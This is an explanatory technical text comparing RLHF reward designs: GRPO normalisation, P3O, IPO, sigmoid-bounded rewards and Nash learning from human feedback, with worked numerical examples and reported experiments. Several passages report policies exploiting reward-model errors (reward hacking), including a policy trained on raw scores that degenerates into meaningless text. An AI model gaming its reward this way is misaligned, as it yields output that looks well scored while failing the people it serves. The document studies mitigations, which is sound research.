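Suppose the scores in a group of four responses are 2, 1, 0 and −3. Their average is zero, so subtracting it gives advantages equal to the scores. Adding 10 to each score gives 12, 11, 10 and 7, which average 10, so the advantages stay the same. The first response scores 1, 2 and 5 points higher than the others, and its RLOO advantage is the mean of these differences, 2.67.

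The last row replaces the scores with win rates within the group, which are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. This reduces the outlier's effect. The fourth response's advantage has the opposite sign to the first's, and its magnitude is one and a half times as large with scores but the same with win rates.

The push on the third response also changes, from zero to negative. This response loses to two of the other three, and its score matches the average only because the fourth response's score lowers the average.

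Neither version is always better. Win rates limit the effect of an error if the reward model's score for the fourth response is wrong, but if the response really is terrible, they don't reflect how terrible, since a score of −300 would give the same win rates as −3. The win rates here come from a scalar reward model, so the choice between scores and win rates is separate from the choice of judge.

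Win rates are one of several ways to treat pairs unequally. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to pairs in which either score is uncertain. In the paper's example, three responses score 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The middle response is slightly below the average, with an advantage of −0.007. But the score of 0.65 is uncertain, so the middle response's comparison with the highest gets a weight of 0.72, while its comparison with the lowest gets 0.94. The middle response's advantage becomes 0.0025, so training now makes that response more likely. Shrinking a response's advantage in proportion to its own uncertainty cannot reverse the sign.

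Like win rates, relative advantages don't measure how good the group is overall, so the update makes the best response more likely even if all of them are bad. *CoRPO* (2025) raises this objection for tasks with checkable answers, where an answer can be better than the others and still be wrong. But a policy has to give its probability to some response, and moving it from worse responses to better ones raises the expected reward. To learn to decline a question, the policy would have to sample a refusal that scores higher than its bad answers.

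Relative advantages also don't remove a bias that affects which response scores higher. Demir and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favours a warm tone when the prompt mentions one group of people and a direct list when it mentions another. This bias is in the differences between scores, so GRPO passes it on to the policy.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 1.87 in the example. The resulting advantages depend on neither the scale of the rewards nor their zero point, so scores of 20, 10, 0 and −30 give the same advantages as 2, 1, 0 and −3. Since GRPO adds the KL penalty separately, a reward model with a larger scale no longer weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

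The division also discards information that the comparisons do contain. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.03 lead to the same advantages too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.01 means that people prefer the better response 50.2% of the time, while a gap of 1 means 73%. After the division, GRPO changes the policy as much for four nearly equal responses as for four very different ones. The gaps between nearly equal responses may be mostly noise in the reward model.

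*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model was trained to recommend items and the reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. When only one recommendation in a group matched any named item, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave it the same advantage whether one person in 40 had named it or all 40 had. One run with a 3-billion-parameter model diverged, with its KL rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with a control on length, so this is a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the problem.

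When right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, dividing by the standard deviation s of a group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update for a prompt is proportional to s with this division and to s² without it. In a group of eight answers, s is 0.5 when four are right and 0.33 when only one is. The update for the group with one right answer is 66% as large as for the group with four with the division, and 44% as large without it.

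The division therefore shifts training toward prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. In a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems, it raised the share of the training signal from such prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division because its developers regard it as a bias. However, Bay and Yearick's simulation shows a benefit from the division, since GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. If all eight answers to a prompt are right or all are wrong, their rewards don't differ, and neither method learns from the prompt.

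When GRPO samples only two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their scores and keeps only which score is higher. Scores of 3 and 2 have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1, and any other unequal pair gives the same result. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO with groups of two therefore optimizes pairwise preferences, as comparison-based methods do.

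### The P3O experiments

Wu and colleagues tested P3O by training a policy with 6 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and policies with 1 and 6 billion parameters for helpful and harmless dialogue. The reward model for each task had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons.

The P3O paper compares P3O with PPO and with an online version of DPO, in which the reward model labels pairs of new responses. It reports each policy's average reward and KL divergence from the fine-tuned starting model, measured on test prompts every 500 updates. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives a KL-reward frontier, which shows how much reward a method achieves at each level of divergence from the starting model.

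On summaries, P3O-V2 reached almost the highest reward of any method, and it needed less KL divergence than the others. DPO learned faster, but its KL was 25% higher at the same reward. In dialogue, P3O-V1 had a better frontier of reward against KL than PPO, and P3O-V2 had a better one than DPO, at both model sizes. The gains in reward were between 0.1 and 0.3.

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the final policies' dialogue responses. It chose P3O's responses over PPO's 57.0% of the time and over the fine-tuned starting model's 69.3% of the time. It also chose P3O's over DPO's about 55% of the time, even though DPO had a slightly higher reward. DPO's KL was higher, so some of its reward may have come from exploiting the reward model.

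Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for PPO, chose the one with the best frontier, and used it for the other methods without further tuning, so the tuning did not favour P3O. They also doubled PPO's batch size so that every method used the same number of responses. P3O's responses averaged 80 tokens and PPO's averaged 109, so a preference for long answers can't explain P3O's win.

But in the GPT-4 comparison with PPO, Wu and colleagues used each method's highest-reward checkpoint, and P3O's had a higher KL (9.83) than PPO's (7.02). The 57.0% win rate therefore reflects both a better update and a policy that had moved further from its starting point.

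All the methods used the same scalar reward model for each task, so the results are evidence about the policy update, not the reward model. They do not show that invariance caused the improvement, because P3O also drops the value function and treats a whole response as one action, whereas PPO assigns credit to each token. A direct test would add artificial offsets to the rewards and measure how much PPO's performance drops. Wu and colleagues instead varied the clipping and the strength of the KL penalty.

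### Stronger baselines than PPO

PPO is no longer the method that a new relative update has to beat. Ahmadian and colleagues compared it with simpler algorithms on the same two kinds of task, using one reward model for all the methods in each setting. Their policies had about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's responses to reference responses from the dataset:

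| Method | Source of the baseline | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value function, with bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Learned baseline, no bootstrapping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses | The other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
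| RLOO, four responses | The other three responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

REINFORCE uses the same running average as its baseline for every prompt, so the prompt offset stays in every advantage, yet it beat PPO in all three settings. Prompt offsets therefore can't be the main reason for PPO's poor results here. The vanilla policy gradient also beat PPO while keeping a learned baseline, which again suggests that bootstrapping causes much of the problem with PPO.

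Removing the offsets should improve results, and RLOO does improve further on REINFORCE. But RLOO also averages several responses per prompt, which reduces noise in other ways, so its gains do not prove that removing the offsets helped.

The size of PPO's deficit may be due more to these particular runs than to the algorithm. On dialogue, Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO policy wrote responses averaging only 17 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and 109 for Wu and colleagues' PPO policy.

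Group-based methods have since become common well beyond RLHF's original tasks. Demir and colleagues used GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model in 2026, and Yao and colleagues trained their coding agent on scores minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. P3O's 2023 experiments include none of these methods. P3O's unclipped update is the same as RLOO's with two responses, so a comparison today would mainly test P3O's clipping and its use of two responses per prompt.

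## Bounded win probabilities and unbounded scores

The scores of a scalar reward model have no upper limit, while a win probability stays between 0 and 1. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that unbounded scores can make the KL penalty useless.

### How apparent certainty defeats the penalty

Their argument has four steps:

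1. Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds. If people prefer response A to response B with probability p, the gap between the two scores is log(p / (1 − p)).
2. Log-odds grow without limit as a preference nears certainty. The gap is 2.2 for a preference of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. For a preference of 1 it is infinite.
3. Small samples make preferences look certain. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A 51% of the time. A pair with only one label always looks unanimous.
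4. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by exp(gap / β). If the gap is infinite, the policy never produces the losing response, however large β is.

Unbounded scores are a bigger problem for DPO than for ordinary RLHF, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. In ordinary RLHF, the separate reward model usually underfits labels that look certain, partly because developers regularize it, so its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model and lacks this protection, although stopping training early still helps.

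If the policy's implied scores differ by z in favour of the chosen response, the DPO loss is −log σ(z), which falls from 0.31 at z = 1 to 0.007 at z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so for a pair with one label, no finite gap minimises the loss and training keeps widening the gap.

### Identity preference optimization

Azar and colleagues' remedy is to maximize the win probability itself. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), looks for the policy π that maximizes

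P(π beats μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where μ is the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this as a game in which π tries to beat a fixed opponent, μ.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer A 90% of the time. The reference policy, which also generated the data, gives each response a probability of one half. Let β be 0.5. The gap between the Bradley–Terry scores is log 9, or about 2.2, so the optimal policy multiplies the even odds by exp(2.2 / 0.5), which is about 81, and produces A about 99% of the time.

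With IPO, the reward for A is its chance of beating a response drawn from the reference policy. Half the time that response is also A, which counts as a 0.5 chance of winning, and half the time it is B, which A beats with probability 0.9. The reward for A is therefore 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.7, and the reward for B is 0.3. The gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4 / 0.5), or 2.2, so the policy produces A about 69% of the time.

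The same calculation for other preferences gives:

| Preference for A | Score gap | Probability of A, using scores | Win-probability gap | Probability of A, using win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 69% | 0.10 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 94% | 0.30 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 98.8% | 0.40 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99.99% | 0.49 | 73% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% | 0.50 | 73% |

If the true probability that a labeller prefers A to B is 0.8, but only two labellers are asked and both choose A, the policy based on scores never chooses B. The policy based on win probabilities raises the probability of choosing A from 65% to 73%.

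IPO can learn from a dataset of comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Let h be the change in the log-odds between the chosen and the rejected response, measured from the reference policy. The loss for each comparison is

(h − 1 / (2β))².

With β = 0.5, the target for h is 1. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again once h passes the target.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that because IPO uses the same target for every pair, it pushes too hard on pairs where one response is only slightly better and not hard enough on pairs where one is much better. This is true of a single label, but opposing labels average out. If 90 out of 100 people choose A over B, 90 labels set a target of 1 for the change in the log-odds of A over B, and 10 set a target of −1. The average loss is lowest at a change of 0.8, which matches the exact solution above (0.4 / 0.5). When each pair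 has only one label, this averaging can happen only across similar pairs.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a problem with three possible responses and no language model. The data had one label for each pair, and the first response won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO produced the first response almost every time at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. When a response never won, DPO drove its probability to zero. Such responses are probably common in real datasets, where most responses appear only once or twice. Later work has adopted IPO for the same reason, including *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other.

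### A fair comparison needs equal KL

The example with two responses doesn't show that win probabilities are a better reward. The policy based on scores moved much further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.63, compared with 0.07 for the policy based on win probabilities. A developer who thinks this is too far can raise β for the scores. With β = 2.75, the policy based on scores also gives A a probability of 69%, so the two policies are identical.

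The same adjustment is possible for any finite gap between two responses. A fair test would therefore try several values of β for each reward and compare the policies' quality at equal KL.

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for methods that train directly on preferences. They showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC differ only in the function that turns the log-odds change into a loss. In a controlled experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues' work, the methods had similar trade-offs between KL and performance, although the best β differed considerably. Results on a summarization task were also similar after tuning β. Much of IPO's apparent advantage may therefore come from a stronger penalty at the same β.

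A bounded reward also needs a sensible β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most exp(1 / β). This limit is about 7.4 when β is 0.5, but about 485 million when β is 0.05.

Bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues described. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, raising the average by G requires a KL divergence of at least 2G², so a gain of 0.3 requires at least 0.18. However, a response that fools the judge can still get a reward close to 1.

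### What changing β cannot undo

A single β applies to every prompt, so it can't always make the two rewards equivalent. Take the earlier prompt, where people prefer A 90% of the time, and add a second prompt with two responses and a preference of 0.999. The reference policy is again even. The two settings below agree on the first prompt but not on the second:

| Reward | β | Better response, first prompt | Better response, second prompt |
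|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.75 | 69% | 93% |
| Win probabilities | 0.5 | 69% | 73% |

Scores therefore lead to larger changes on prompts with near-certain preferences. This is useful when the certainty is real, for instance when one response is dangerous and the other is safe, but harmful when it comes from too few labels or an error in the reward model.

The same thing happens within a prompt that has three or more responses. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example in which two responses beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10. If the reference response is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

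Moving from a 50% to a 91% chance of beating the reference response also raises the score by 2.3 points, so it multiplies the odds by the same factor of 10. With the win probability as the reward, the step from 50% to 91% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies them by 1.01. Changing β makes both effects larger or smaller, but can't make them equal.

Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the win probability as the reward:

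reward = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference response)).

One goal for the policy is to write as the initial model would if it produced only good responses, where a response is good if people would prefer it to the reference response. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(reward), so to meet this goal the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

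This reward has an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit. When a response scores well below the reference response, the reward rises almost linearly with the score. Above the reference, the reward flattens, so training concentrates on prompts where the policy still does badly.

The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance of being good on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total. The transformed rewards favour the first response by a factor of 1.8 because it is more likely to be good in both respects.

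Subtracting the reference response's score is necessary to cancel the prompt offset. Without the subtraction, scores of 1 and 2 would become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88, but a prompt offset of 5 would raise those probabilities to 0.998 and 0.999. The policy would learn almost nothing from the difference between the two responses.

The difference between two responses' win probabilities also depends on the reference response. If the two responses score 5 and 7 points above a weak reference response, their win probabilities differ by less than 0.01. If the reference response scores halfway between them, their win probabilities differ by 0.46. A fixed reference response can therefore become less useful as the policy improves. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the initial model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference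 score. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference responses.

In experiments close to the fair test described above, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO at several penalty strengths, using reward models with 220 million parameters. At a given KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates.

One of the two measures favoured the transformation, because it counted a response as helpful only if it beat the 85th percentile of the initial model's responses, which was also the reference level in training. The other measure doesn't have this problem, because it used a larger PaLM 2 model to compare the responses with random ones from the initial model.

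### A sigmoid on a scalar reward model

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the win probability directly. They sample M responses to the prompt from the initial model and calculate

reward = average over the M responses of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference response)).

Here r is an ordinary scalar reward model, so each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new response beats one of the reference responses. Early in training, the policy's responses score about the same as the reference responses, where the sigmoid is steepest. As the policy improves, the curve flattens, and further increases in score add less to each term.

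The first experiments trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. The researchers compared the sigmoid with raw scores and seven other methods after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval measures the win rate against the initial model, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. Some of the results were:

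| Reward for PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO (initial model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained on raw scores stopped writing sensible text. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it produced a string of technical and decorative words with almost no meaning.

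The comparison doesn't hold KL divergence equal. The standard KL penalty coefficient β was 0.005, which is a much weaker penalty relative to scores that can reach 5 or more than to a reward that can't exceed 1. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 for raw scores, the win rate improved. Capping the raw scores had a similar effect.

Rescaling the rewards so that the lowest and highest seen so far became 0 and 1 also produced most of the sigmoid's gain, although it did not compress high scores more than low ones. It gained 17 points over the initial model on AlpacaEval, compared with 21 for the sigmoid. The size of the reward therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the curve, at least in one pass through the data. During a second pass, the win rate fell with rescaling but stayed high with the sigmoid, so the shape may matter more in longer training.

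Limiting the scores may not help if the limit moves during training. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0%, possibly because the upper limit rose with the scores.

Fu and colleagues also varied the design of the sigmoid reward:

- **Number of reference responses.** One worked about as well as ten.
- **No reference response.** Applying the sigmoid to the raw score was much worse than using one reference response, as the prompt offset would suggest.
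- **A later rise.** Shifting the curve so that it was flat at the start slowed early learning, and the policy still exploited the reward model later.

They also checked whether the calculated win probabilities matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, but above that a higher probability didn't reliably indicate higher quality. The sigmoid reduces the reward for moving further into this range but doesn't remove it.

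In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained four models on dialogue, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 model's win rate eventually fell to zero with PPO and raw scores, but training stayed stable with the sigmoid. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-4B trained steadily with either reward.

The benefit was smaller with GRPO. The Llama model finished with a win rate of about 62% using the sigmoid and 52% using raw scores, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores (84% versus 81%). One likely reason is that GRPO's rescaling already makes the size of the rewards matter less. Fu and colleagues also think that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from keeping PPO's value function stable, and GRPO has no value function. They prove an upper bound on the variance of the total reward, but with their settings the bound is about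 a million, far too loose to explain the improvement. A simpler explanation is that the value function is easier to learn when the final reward always lies between 0 and 1.

DPO reached about 74% on the Llama model, well above both GRPO runs, even though its implied scores are unbounded. It trained on only a tenth of the data, which may have prevented the overfitting that Azar and colleagues describe. The result suggests that their analysis of infinite score gaps poorly predicts the outcome of short training runs.

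The sigmoid barely raised the win rate of the best checkpoint in each run. It mainly helped by keeping the policy good for longer, so the developer did not have to choose as precisely when to stop training.

All these experiments used scalar reward models, so a reward can be bounded without a judge that reads two responses. Xu and colleagues present a pairwise judge but also give the same sigmoid formula for scalar models. A scalar model can also learn win probabilities directly. Tang and colleagues point out that if it is trained on comparisons with a squared loss instead of the usual logistic loss, its scores match each response's win probability against the data, apart from an added constant and the choice of scale.

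### When the highest score doesn't win most often

Munos and colleagues give an example in which different policies maximise the two rewards, even though the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69). People therefore prefer the second response to the first 90% of the time, the third to the first 67% of the time, and the second to the third 82% of the time.

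If the policy can be anything, always giving the second response is best by both measures. Now suppose that the policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second. Two of the policies that satisfy this condition are:

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.732 |
| Third only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

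The mixed policy has the highest average score of any allowed policy, since (1/3) · log 9 = 0.732. But the third response beats it more often than not:

(2/3) · (2/3) + (1/3) · (2/11) = 50/99, or 50.5%.

The first product is the chance that the mixed policy gives the first response and loses, and the second is the chance that it gives the second response and loses. The mixed policy usually gives the weakest response. Its average score is higher only because it sometimes gives the second response, which scores far above the others. The win probability is only slightly higher for a large score lead than for a moderate one, so the occasional strong responses don't make up for the frequent weak ones.

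The difference is small, and the constraint is unusual. Munos and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty could produce something similar if it strongly constrained the balance between the first two responses but not how often the policy chose the third. The standard penalty wouldn't do this because it applies the same β to both.

The example supports maximizing win probability, but it doesn't favour a pairwise judge. A scalar reward model with these three scores predicts every preference correctly, so a developer could use it to calculate the win probabilities and choose the third response.

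## Preferences that no single score can represent

A developer can calculate win probabilities from a scalar reward model as long as its scores predict people's preferences. No set of scores can predict preferences that form a cycle, in which most people prefer response A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

### Why scores cannot form a cycle

If some scores reproduced those three majorities, then r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities give r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so replacing the logistic function with another rule for turning scores into probabilities doesn't remove the contradiction.

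Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the converse, that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores always gives the higher score to the response that the majority prefers. They also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to rule out cycles.

The Bradley–Terry model requires preferences to be free of cycles, and it also constrains how strong they can be relative to one another. If 70% of people prefer response A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, scores can still rank the responses correctly, but they can't match all three percentages.

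### Consistent people with a cyclic majority

Nobody has to be confused for a cycle to arise. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of people, each with a consistent ranking:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | C | A | B |
| Type 2 | B | C | A |
| Type 3 | A | B | C |

Types 1 and 3 prefer A to B, types 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and types 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each majority is two thirds.

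A scalar reward model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons gives all the responses the same score. A small imbalance between the types breaks the tie. If the types make up 32%, 32% and 36% of the population, then 68% of people prefer A to B, 68% prefer B to C, and 64% prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are about 0.05 for A, 0 for B and −0.05 for C. A policy that maximizes the score always gives A, although 64% of people prefer C to A. If type 2 were the largest group instead, the policy would always give B.

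Another policy gives A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. Each response wins exactly half of its comparisons against this mixture, so no policy can beat it. If type 2 becomes the largest group, these shares change by at most 8 percentage points, while the score-maximizing policy switches entirely to a different response.

Munos and colleagues think the mixture better reflects a diverse population, but it doesn't match responses to individual people. When the three types are equally common, the equilibrium gives everyone their first, second and third choices equally often. Always giving A produces the same average rank across the population but always favours the same group. A policy that could tell which type was asking could give everyone their first choice.

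The contrast also requires little or no KL penalty. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that gives each response equally often, the policy trained on scores gives A about 68% of the time, B 24% and C 8%.

### A policy that no other policy beats

The mixture in the example solves a general problem that Munos and colleagues propose in place of maximizing a score. They look for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

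max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Learning from preferences can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. The rules are the same for both players, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Munos and colleagues call this approach Nash learning from human feedback.

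IPO also maximizes a win probability, but against a fixed opponent. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that a policy trained this way may still lose to some third policy.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the same response, rather than mixing several, if and only if one response beats every other by a majority. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. A scalar reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for every pair would also rank the fourth response first, so this cycle makes no difference to the final policy.

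With a KL penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The game now penalizes each player for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. However, the guarantee applies to the payoff including the penalties, so the equilibrium policy can lose more than half of its plain comparisons to a policy that has moved further from the reference.

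### The Nash-MD update

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD. The letters MD stand for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a probability distribution in limited steps. When the possible responses to a prompt can be listed, each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current policy π with the reference policy to form an opponent m, where m(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ). The step size is η.
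2. Calculate each response's probability of beating a response drawn from m.
3. Make the new probability of each response proportional to m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m)).

Suppose the reference policy in the cycle with two-thirds majorities gives each response equally often. The current policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, with η = 1 and β = 0.25. The blended opponent gives A 53% of the time and B and C 23% each. Against it, A wins 50% of the time, B 45% and C 55%. The new policy gives A 53%, B 22% and C 25%. C gains the most because it beats the overused A. Further rounds move the policy toward equal thirds.

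For this listed version, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a language model. With a step size that shrinks over time, the KL divergence between the latest policy and the equilibrium is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)) after T rounds. This bound is weak when β is small. With the β of 0.008 from their experiment, it is still about 12.5 after 10,000 rounds.

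Language models need a version that works from samples:

1. The current policy writes a response y to a prompt.
2. The opponent writes a response y′ to the same prompt. At each token, it blends the next-token predictions of the current policy and the reference policy, with a weight α on the reference.
3. The pairwise preference model returns P(y beats y′).
4. The update changes the log-probability of y in proportion to P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

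A policy beats itself half the time, so 1/2 serves as the baseline and the method needs no value function. The policy plays against itself when α = 0 and always against the fixed reference policy when α = 1. Blending token by token isn't the same as blending the probabilities of whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference for later work.

### Scores that depend on the training comparisons

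Munos and colleagues' second argument against scalar reward models is that the models' scores can depend on which responses labellers compare, even when people's preferences stay the same.

Suppose a policy writes both responses in each training pair. With unlimited data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model correctly predicts how often each response beats a random response from that policy, but it may be wrong about how often one particular response beats another.

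In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, suppose B makes up 60% of the responses and A and C make up 20% each. A usually beats B, the most common response, so it wins 57% of its comparisons overall, against 50% for B and 43% for C, and the scalar model ranks A first. If C makes up 60% instead, the model ranks B first, and if A makes up 60%, it ranks C first. An ideal pairwise preference model would return two thirds for each pair in all three cases.

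The problem also arises without cycles. Score differences don't depend on how often each response appears when the Bradley–Terry model can match the true preferences exactly, but Munos and colleagues prove that they do in every other case.

A scalar reward model's dependence on its training distribution matters when developers repeat the pipeline with an improved policy, because the new responses differ from those in earlier comparisons. Munos and colleagues argue that developers would have to retrain a scalar model completely, but could keep a pairwise model and add new data. They concede that with limited data or an imperfect model, a pairwise model also depends on the training distribution, because it is less accurate where it has fewer training examples. Real training always has both limitations, so although scalar models have an extra source of error, pairwise models may also be less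 accurate on new responses.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested their method on the Reddit summarization task. They trained a pairwise preference model and a scalar reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. They then trained smaller policies for 10,000 steps, and a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the resulting summaries. The table shows how often each policy beat the RLHF baseline, which they had trained with the scalar model:

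| Weight on the reference policy (α) | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model beat it 94.3% of the time, while the RLHF policy beat it 99.0% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that the first policy learned to exploit the preference model's errors on comparisons with that one opponent. Another possible cause is that the win probability flattens when the policy already beats its opponent nearly every time.

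The best result is less certain than its margin of error suggests. Each win rate comes from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, but this doesn't account for differences between training runs. The win rates for α = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 fall and then rise, which suggests that these differences were large.

Munos and colleagues meant the experiment to show that Nash learning works in practice. They say it isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, because each relies on a different learned model whose quality also affects the results. The policies' KL divergences from the starting model weren't matched either.

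The results contain an apparent cycle. The RLHF policy beat the self-play policy 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat one of the averaged policies 51.2% of the time, and that averaged policy beat the RLHF policy 51.0% of the time. All three margins are within measurement error, so the cycle could easily be noise. The policy with α = 0.125 beat all the others, so choosing among the finished policies didn't require a mixture.

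### Later Nash-type methods

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win probabilities during training. Their method, INPO, lets the current policy write two responses to each prompt and asks a judge which is better. Let h be the change in the log-odds between the chosen and the rejected response, measured from a blend of the current and reference policies. The loss is

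(h − 1 / (2η))²,

where η here is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The loss has the same form as IPO's, but the responses are new in each round and the policy competes against its latest version.

The researchers trained a model based on Llama 3 8B for three rounds, with either a scalar or a pairwise judge. They compared it with iterative DPO, which also collects new responses each round, and with SPPO, another self-play method. The results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard:

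| Method | Judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Scalar | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Pairwise | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Scalar | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6% | 37.8% |

With the same scalar judge, INPO scored 9.3 points higher on AlpacaEval than iterative DPO. A scalar judge can't represent a cycle, so most of INPO's advantage doesn't come from handling cycles. Using the pairwise judge added another 5.0 points, but that gain may come from greater accuracy on pairs that aren't part of a cycle.

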